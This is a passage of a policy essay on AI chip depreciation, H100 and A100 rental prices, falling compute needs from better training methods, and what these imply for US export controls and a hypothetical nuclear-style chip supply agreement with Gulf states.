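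The companies disagree about how long their equipment will stay useful. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, and took charges of about $920 million on equipment it was retiring early. In the same reporting season Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Cooper does not take the difference as a sign of fraud. Under accounting rules, a useful life is how long the company expects to use the equipment, and a company that overestimates it will have to report a loss later.

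Zeoli offers a useful compromise: six years may be the right depreciation period, but charging an equal amount each year is wrong. By Zeoli's estimate, an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Earnings fell because the same amount of work sold for less. If the chip earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years, about half of its six-year earnings will have come in the first two.

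A regulator can learn little from the period over which a company depreciates its chips in its accounts. That period reflects how long the company expects to use the chips, and a company that underestimates can keep using a chip after its book value reaches zero.

### What happened to rents in 2026

The hourly rental price of an H100 fell steeply for two years and then rose. Zeoli's figures run to September 2026, and the last row comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

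| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | more than $8 | Early market price |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot (short-term) |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |

Different types of price are not strictly comparable. In October, for example, the median advertised H100 rent was $3.53, well above what customers in the transaction index were paying. But differences in method cannot explain why the price of one-year contracts rose 38 per cent in five months.

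Kshirsagar published a second article, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, about two months after one-year contract prices reached their low. On 17 December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. Kshirsagar argued that prices had collapsed to running costs plus a small margin because Nvidia's new chips were arriving faster than buyers of old ones could absorb them. By the following autumn, H100 rents were roughly 30 per cent higher.

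His description of the margin was also wrong, if Zeoli's cost estimates are right. Zeoli estimates that electricity and data-centre space for an A100 cost about $0.40 an hour, while the chip rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour when it introduced the chip in 2020. The rent has since fallen by about 18 per cent a year, but it is still more than twice the running cost.

The A100's rise in 2026 is less certain than the H100's, because the autumn range extends both above and below Kshirsagar's December figure. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* provides the clearest evidence of a rise. Short-term A100 rents on Ornn's index rose 20 per cent between March and September, and the share of listed A100s rented out went from 74 to 90 per cent, even though providers listed more of them. CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, reported rising prices for A100s,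 H100s and H200s early in the year. In August it disclosed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Since the summer of 2023, the H100's rental price has halved about every two years, while tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years. Unlike radioactive decay, however, the fall in rental prices can reverse if demand recovers.

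### Whether scarcity explains the rents

Nearly everyone who publishes evidence on this question has money at stake. CoreWeave rents out old chips and borrows against its equipment, so it benefits if lenders believe that chips keep their value. Nvidia, whose finance chief says that six-year-old A100s are still fully used, wants customers to feel safe buying new chips. Ornn sells price data. Burry's fund, by contrast, had disclosed options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares fell. CoreWeave's contract is better evidence than any of these parties' forecasts because a customer has committed money to it, though one contract may cover few chips.

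Scarcity probably explains much of the rise. Zeoli reports that providers had sold out of H100s for immediate rental by March. Ornn also publishes prices for longer contracts and uses them to estimate what a chip would rent for in the fourth and fifth years. The estimate is 47 per cent of the current price for an H100, and about a third for the newer H200 and B200. These are not binding offers, but they come from a company that argues old chips hold their value, and they suggest that today's rents for the newer chips will not last.

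The same calculation gives 74 per cent for the A100, which has already lost most of its scarcity value. It also does some jobs cheaply. Ornn compared the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token. At full use, a million tokens of output cost $0.12 on A100s and $0.27 on H100s. The two results come from different test set-ups, so the gap may partly reflect the software. An older model that uses all its weights for every token cost about the same to run on either chip.

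Software has also helped old chips keep their value. Analysts at Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, say that newer programs make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch (Ma 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). They also list China's black market among the reasons, so export controls may themselves be holding up prices.

Kshirsagar's strongest objection is that a data centre unable to get more power could earn more by replacing its old chips with new ones that do several times as much work per watt. This is true where the building can take the new chips, but Nvidia's latest racks need liquid cooling and far more power in one spot than many older buildings can supply. The owner of such a building may do best to keep the A100s.

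New supply could therefore lower rents sharply without taking many chips out of use. An owner has a reason to keep an A100 running until its rent falls below about $0.40 an hour, or until something better can use its space and power.

### Losing ground to the frontier

Leading developers stop training their largest models on a chip long before it is worthless. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 100 days on 29,000 H100s. Finishing it in the same time on A100s would take about 93,000 chips and nearly twice as much electricity. The A100 also lacks the 8-bit arithmetic that many developers now use for training, so the gap is wider in practice. Developers usually move older chips to inference, experiments or smaller models.

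The larger cause is that the leaders keep buying. Epoch AI's figures have frontier training runs growing about fivefold a year. A fixed collection of chips that could have completed the largest run of 2023 could manage only a small part of the largest run of 2026:

1 ÷ 5^3 = 1/125

Better algorithms do not change this ratio if the owner of the old chips has the same methods as the leaders. If the leaders keep those methods secret for a year, the owner falls further behind. There is a hint in Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training that leading runs have been growing more slowly than fivefold. If so, the old chips also fall behind more slowly.

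Nuclear weapons have no comparable frontier. A state with a simple fission bomb is behind a state with hydrogen bombs, but its bomb would destroy as much of a city today as in 1945.

### Better methods on the same chips

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then assumed that a model's place on it depends on training operations and on the quality of the methods:

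capability = k × ln(operations) + b

Here k is how much extra computing helps and b is how good the methods are. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, since the models in each family used the same methods at different sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is then:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, developers need a sixth as many operations to reach the same capability after one year, and 1/216 as many after three. The result depends heavily on the rate, for which Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50.

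| Yearly gain in efficiency | Saving after three years | H100s needed for 100 days to match a 10^26 run of today |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 29,000 |
| 3 times | 27 times | about 1,100 |
| 6 times | 216 times | about 134 |
| 50 times | 125,000 times | less than one |

Neither end of the range is very credible. The lowest would mean that methods had not improved at all, and the highest would put a leading model within reach of a single chip by 2029. The second row uses an older estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes as its central figure. Most of the spread comes from k. The first two Llama families imply gains of about five and four times a year, and the third, Llama 3.1, about twenty. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third result but had no good reason to leave it out.

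The figure of 216 is uncertain for other reasons too. A single scale hides differences between skills, and most of the tests involve mathematics and reasoning, so the rate for cyberattacks or biology could be quite different. The model also assumes that methods improve equally at every size of run, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check. If some of the new methods work only on very large runs, the owner of 134 H100s gains less than the table shows. The estimate covers the final training run but not the experiments needed to discover the methods, so a group that has to rediscover them needs many more chips. The past rate also may not continue for three more years, although AI systems that do research could make it faster.

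Even at the cautious estimate of threefold a year, the capability that a fixed stock of chips can produce grows quickly. Old chips can already do more than their makers could have expected. *DumpsterCluster* ran a 70-billion-parameter model on V100s that cost about $60 each. When Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017, it sold for around $10,000 and no language model of that size existed.

### Smuggled and discarded chips

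Depreciation offers supporters of export controls some reassurance. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling were about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the stock has since grown to about 50 million, the smuggled chips are now little more than 1 per cent of it. A government that wants its own companies to stay ahead can therefore tolerate past smuggling, as long as it stops further smuggling.

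A government worried about what someone could do with those chips should draw the opposite conclusion. All 660,000 together could complete about 23 training runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same chips could produce nearly 5,000 models of that quality in 100 days by the end of 2029, and most of the chips would still be working. A group that wanted one such model would then need only about one five-thousandth of the stock for 100 days.

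Old chips also become easier to get without smuggling. As large companies replace their hardware, used chips go to dealers and small buyers, who are the hardest owners to track with a register. American controls on AI chips don't cover the V100 because it is too slow. Yet 6,000 V100s have about the same peak speed as 760 H100s, the number at which BIS now requires a licence for a rental. At $60 each they would cost $360,000, plus servers, networking and a building with more than three times the electricity the H100s would need. V100s do exist in such quantities, since Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran 27,756 of them in one supercomputer.

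Training a large model on chips as old as V100s would be slow, and each has much less memory than an H100, so engineers would have to split the model into more pieces. A government or a large company would rarely choose to do this, but a group that cannot buy better chips might.

### Whether buyers have to come back

If chips lose their value quickly, a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier has to return every year or two, and each sale gives the supplier another chance to set terms or refuse. In this respect, fast depreciation makes chips easier to control than plutonium, which a buyer needs to obtain only once. If a customer breaks an agreement, the seller can punish it by withholding newer chips, leaving it with ageing hardware while its rivals upgrade.

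How well this threat works depends on what the buyer wants. It should work well against a company competing with OpenAI or Google, because without new chips that company would be far behind within two or three years. It works poorly against a buyer that already has enough chips for its purpose, because that buyer can keep nearly all of them running for five years or more, and improved methods will make up for the lack of new hardware many times over. A tritium supplier has more leverage of this kind, because a warhead without fresh tritium gets weaker no matter how skilled its owner becomes.

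The supplier also has weak financial leverage over the customer. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 from late 2023 earned back its $40,000 cost in under two years. A customer cut off in the third year has therefore already recovered its costs, and it keeps the chips unless the contract requires it to return them.

Huang would add that a customer who fears being cut off will look for another supplier, which is why China has supported Huawei's chips. Huawei's output is still so small that this is more of a worry for the 2030s than for now, but a supplier that uses its leverage often will lose it sooner.

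### Limits that have to move

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors will have to monitor more and more hardware, or start by monitoring a lot of it, because each level of ability takes less and less. The arithmetic is harsh. Suppose that BIS wanted its limit of 12,000,000 TPP to keep out customers who could train a model above some fixed standard. At a sixfold yearly gain, the equivalent limit three years later would be:

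12,000,000 ÷ 216 ≈ 56,000 TPP

That is between three and four H100s, fewer than an ordinary server contains. If BIS instead wanted to keep catching only customers near the frontier, and frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would have to raise the limit 125-fold, to the equivalent of about 95,000 H100s.

A limit meant for frontier developers can still work even though it goes out of date, because officials can revise it every year and those developers are few and easy to find. But a limit tied to a fixed level of danger has to keep falling, and it would soon cover more small users than anyone could police. Even at the slower rate, a threefold fall each year, it would drop to about 28 H100s after three years, a number many research groups own.

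### How long a head start lasts

Chip controls can still delay a dangerous ability, even if they cannot keep it away from old hardware for good. Suppose that a group has a hundredth of the computing used in a leading run and learns the new methods as they appear. The time it needs to match that run is:

ln(100) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years

The wait is 4.2 years if the yearly gain is threefold and 1.2 years if it is fiftyfold. Waiting would not help a group that had a hundredth of the uranium needed for a bomb.

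The value of a two- or three-year delay depends on how defenders use it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview so that companies could repair the flaws it had found, and a delay of two or three years before weaker developers caught up would give those companies far longer. By the time a gang could train such a model on second-hand chips, its targets might have fixed most of the flaws that the model could find. Power stations and hospital equipment would be more vulnerable, because some of them run for 20 years on software that nobody updates.

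## A nuclear-style supply agreement applied to a chip deal

Suppose that in January 2027 a state orders 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the United States approves the sale on the terms it sets for nuclear exports. The buyer promises to use the chips peacefully, admit inspectors, get American consent before passing them on, accept conditions on what it produces with them, and return them if it breaks the agreement. Each promise is modeled on a requirement in section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which sets nine nonproliferation criteria for nuclear cooperation agreements, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group.

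Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 B200s can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 13 days, which allows 28 runs a year. They draw about 200 megawatts, including cooling, and cost $4 billion at an assumed $40,000 each.

### What the Gulf states have agreed to

An order of that size is realistic. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites press reports from May 2025 that the United States would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth of these, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

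The official approvals that followed were smaller. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026 BIS went further for the UAE by listing recipients that need no licence (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Saudi Arabia has no such list, so Humain still needs licences.

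Building continues in both countries. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start up before the end of the year. Humain announced plans that month for another 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain says the expansion involves about 27,000 chips, and deliveries of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems are to begin in 2027 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)).

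| Term | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; reportedly 500,000 a year for the whole country | 35,000 for Humain in November 2025; no public annual total |
| Who operates the data centres | G42 and American companies | Humain and American partners |
| Security and reporting | "Rigorous" requirements, text not public | The same |
| Re-export and resale | Inside the UAE, no licence if the recipient and all end users are on the list | Licence for sales to or within the country |
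| Remote users | The general rule of November 2026; any further terms not public | The same |

The chip deal is missing several terms that a nuclear agreement would spell out. Just Security asked in 2025 what security conditions would attach to the chips, who could use the data centres remotely, and what the penalties for a violation would be. The July 2026 rule settles who may receive chips but doesn't answer those questions, and it prints "reserved" in place of the addresses of G42 and Core42. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* also raises the question of whether the governments privately agreed on a longer delivery schedule or the United States kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage.

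Saudi Arabia's nuclear deal with the United States is much more open than the chip deal. The two governments signed it, along with a separate safeguards agreement, in July 2026 (Energy Department, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The administration sent both texts to Congress on 24 August, and the Arms Control Association (2026) has published an analysis of them. Critics can therefore object to particular provisions, such as the one that could let the kingdom enrich uranium. People outside the chip negotiations can't examine whatever Humain promised about its remote users.

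### Peaceful use

A country that buys American nuclear technology promises not to use it for explosives or any other military purpose. The United States has not asked the UAE for such a promise on chips, and the July rule lists the Emirati Ministry of Defense and armed forces among the approved recipients.

The imaginary contract would therefore need a list of forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or breaking into other countries' networks. An air force could still use the chips to plan aircraft maintenance. But the chips look much the same whichever job they are doing, and the forbidden jobs get easier to hide as the chips age. Suppose that in the first year, all 100,000 chips at the site need 13 days to train a model capable of serious cyberattacks. If better methods cut the number of operations needed threefold a year, about 400 chips could train an equally capable model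 in the same time by the end of the fifth year. If they cut the number sixfold a year, 13 chips would be enough.

BIS avoids this problem by approving users instead of uses. A company that wants to join the Emirati list applies to BIS, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. An inspector can check a name against a list far more easily than establish what a program is for. But an approved user can still do forbidden work, and by the fifth year that work would need only a small part of the building.

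### Inspectors and broken chips

The administration told Congress that it would transfer no nuclear material, equipment or components to Saudi Arabia under the agreement until the bilateral safeguards agreement was in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. A chip contract could easily copy that sequence by barring deliveries until inspectors have access to the site.

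Chip inspectors would also have a simpler job in one respect, because hardly any state could secretly manufacture advanced AI chips. The IAEA introduced the additional protocol, a more intrusive form of inspection, in the 1990s after Iraq and North Korea had run secret nuclear programmes that ordinary inspections missed. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol (Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). A buyer of chips could hide some of its purchases, but the supplier knows exactly how many it delivered, so inspectors would start from a reliable figure.

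In the second year, inspectors visit the site to count the chips. At 72 chips to a rack, the site has about 1,400 racks, few enough to check one by one. Remote checks of the chips' locations can cover the months between visits.

Chips that fail are harder to deal with. If 1 per cent fail each year, the buyer will report about 1,000 dead chips annually, and it could easily sell 1,000 working chips and report them as dead. That would be a serious loss, about three times the number of chips a Chinese company may rent from a data centre without triggering BIS's licence requirement. The remedy is to make the buyer keep every dead chip until an inspector has checked its serial number.

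Little is known about how the real deals handle inspection. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and the Commerce Department said it would monitor both companies "on an ongoing basis". In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish its requirements for site security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries. It argued mainly that companies need certainty before they invest. Publication would also let Congress and neighbouring states judge whether the inspections are meaningful.

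### A foreign tenant

In the third year the buyer rents 2,000 of its chips to a Singaporean company whose parent is in Shanghai. The chips stay in the building, so the buyer has kept its promise not to pass them on.

The July rule requires BIS to have approved "all end users" of chips that enter the UAE without a licence. But American export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. A tenant who rents computing power uses the chips without receiving them, and for years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export.

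The November 2026 rule covers this tenant, because 2,000 B200s are about six times the rule's limit. Under the July rule, a place on the Emirati list does not override the restrictions in part 744 of the regulations, where BIS later put its data-centre rule. G42 would therefore face the same licence requirement if it served Chinese companies on this scale, even though it can import chips freely.

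The nuclear restriction is still broader. A nuclear buyer needs American consent before it retransfers goods to any third country, while the November rule applies only to customers tied to Macau or an embargoed country. A German tenant could rent half the site without American consent. Even a sale of the chips to a German company would apparently need no licence, unless the unpublished conditions forbid it.

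A stricter contract could require consent for every large tenant, whatever its nationality, and let inspectors see the bills. But foreign tenants are much of the reason for building these sites. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE, and the Middle East Institute expects American companies to serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf. Commercial success would therefore give the supplier more foreign users to check.

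### A model that leaves the building

In the fourth year the buyer finishes training a strong model and publishes the weights. This is a plausible step for a Gulf state. In 2023 a G42 company and its partners released Jais, an Arabic and English model, for anyone to download, and a government institute in Abu Dhabi has done the same with its Falcon models.

A contract could attach conditions to the weights, as American nuclear agreements do to plutonium from a customer's reactor. The buyer might have to keep the weights on guarded machines and ask the supplier before sharing them. If the buyer broke these conditions, the supplier could punish it but could not recover the copies. American export law also no longer includes a general control on weights, since BIS repealed it in November.

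The Gulf deals partly avoid the problem because American companies will reportedly operate four-fifths of the chips. If OpenAI trains a model on chips in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI owns the model, and the UAE has no weights to publish unless somebody steals them. The American share therefore serves some of the purpose of a condition on derived material in a nuclear agreement. But it doesn't restrict the models that G42 trains on its own fifth, which at 100,000 chips a year is as large as the whole imaginary deal.

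Under this arrangement, the American company also brings its own valuable model weights into another state's territory and needs protection from the host, a danger that reactor exporters do not face. Just Security mentions a proposal for "data embassies", in which American law would govern the data stored in such centres, but it was unclear whether officials had adopted it or whether the local partners would accept it.

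### Sending the chips back

In the fifth year, inspectors discover that the buyer has sold several thousand chips to an embargoed country. The United States demands the rest back.

Section 123 normally requires the United States to keep the right to demand back what it supplied if the other country tests a nuclear explosive or abandons its IAEA safeguards. The right also covers plutonium made with the supplied goods. The UAE accepted a broader version in 2009. According to an official summary posted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the UAE made its policy of not enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel legally binding, and the United States may stop cooperating and demand the goods back if the UAE breaks that commitment. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that no other American nuclear agreement had such a condition.

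Chips are much easier to move than a reactor. After five years of operation, a reactor is radioactive and stands inside thousands of tonnes of concrete, so the supplier has almost no practical way to take it back. The 1,400 racks weigh about 1,900 tonnes and would fit into fewer than 20 large cargo planes.

The supplier would get back chips worth much less than when it sold them. If the B200's value falls 18 per cent a year, as rents for the A100 have since 2020, the $4 billion purchase would be worth about $1.5 billion after five years. If it halves every two years, as the H100's rent has, the purchase would be worth about $700 million. The supplier might also have to pay that amount to get the chips back. The American nuclear agreement with India, for example, requires whichever side demands its goods back to pay their market value.

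Meanwhile, the buyer has had time for about 140 training runs of 10^26 operations. At a terabyte each, the final models would fit on a few hard drives, which the buyer could keep. By contrast, a nuclear supplier that recovered its fuel and the plutonium made from it would leave the buyer with no material from the deal to make a bomb.

Returning the chips would still leave the buyer able to run far fewer copies of its models and unable to easily train the next one. Better methods have also made the chips more capable than they were on delivery, so a supplier that fears misuse has more reason to want them back in the fifth year than in the first, even at a loss.

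The bigger problem is that a buyer willing to break the agreement may also refuse to return anything. Just Security raises the possibility of a Gulf state trying to seize chips if AI became important enough to it. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor the July rule mentions a right to demand the chips back. The public documents point to weaker penalties, mainly an end to new supplies. If American companies ran the site, they could also cut off the buyer's access, as long as they still controlled the building.

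Another possible substitute is a chip that stops working unless the supplier keeps renewing its permission. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, describes such operating licences. The buyer would not have to return the chips, because they would be useless once the permission lapsed. But a foreign government could then shut down chips that a hospital or ministry relied on, and a hacker might be able to do the same. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them.

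### Terms that suit chips better than reactors

The breach in the fifth year hurts the supplier so much because all 100,000 chips arrived at the start. Under a different contract, the supplier could deliver 20,000 chips a year, with each delivery depending on the result of the previous inspection. A reactor cannot usefully be delivered in fifths, because it is no use until it is complete. Instalments of chips also suit the buyer, because later deliveries can include newer models. By the fifth year, the buyer would have only one more delivery to lose and nearly all its older chips would still work, so the supplier would have some leverage but not a decisive amount.

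Approvals for chips can also be much shorter. The Saudi nuclear agreement runs for 30 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which makes sense for power stations that may operate for 60. The July rule gave G42 and Core42 about nine months. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Nuclear supply has no equivalent to a foreign buyer changing nationality, which would put the companies more firmly under American law. The expiry date lets BIS change the terms early if the data centres take on unsuitable tenants. As published, though, the expiry affects only future transactions and does not require the companies to switch off chips they already have.

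A chip deal can also end with the chips being destroyed, whereas plutonium from a reactor needs guarding for as long as anyone can plan ahead. If 1 per cent of the chips fail each year, about 90,000 of the original chips will still work in January 2037. At the two rates of decline used above, the whole purchase would then be worth between $125 million and $550 million. The supplier could write into the contract an option to buy the chips back at that point and shred them while an inspector watches, which would keep them out of the second-hand market.

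| Promise | For chips | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Rewritten | The United States lets the Emirati armed forces receive AI chips, and inspectors can check approved users more easily than purposes |
| Inspection | Carried over | Chips have serial numbers and the supplier knows how many it delivered, provided that the buyer keeps dead chips for inspection |
| No retransfer without consent | Rewritten | A ban on moving chips does not stop foreign tenants, so rentals need a rule of their own |
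| Conditions on derived material | Without a counterpart | The supplier cannot trace or recover copied weights, and BIS has repealed its control on them |
| Return after a breach | Rewritten | The racks are easy to ship but lose value, and the models stay behind, so suppliers rely on stopping deliveries or cutting off access |
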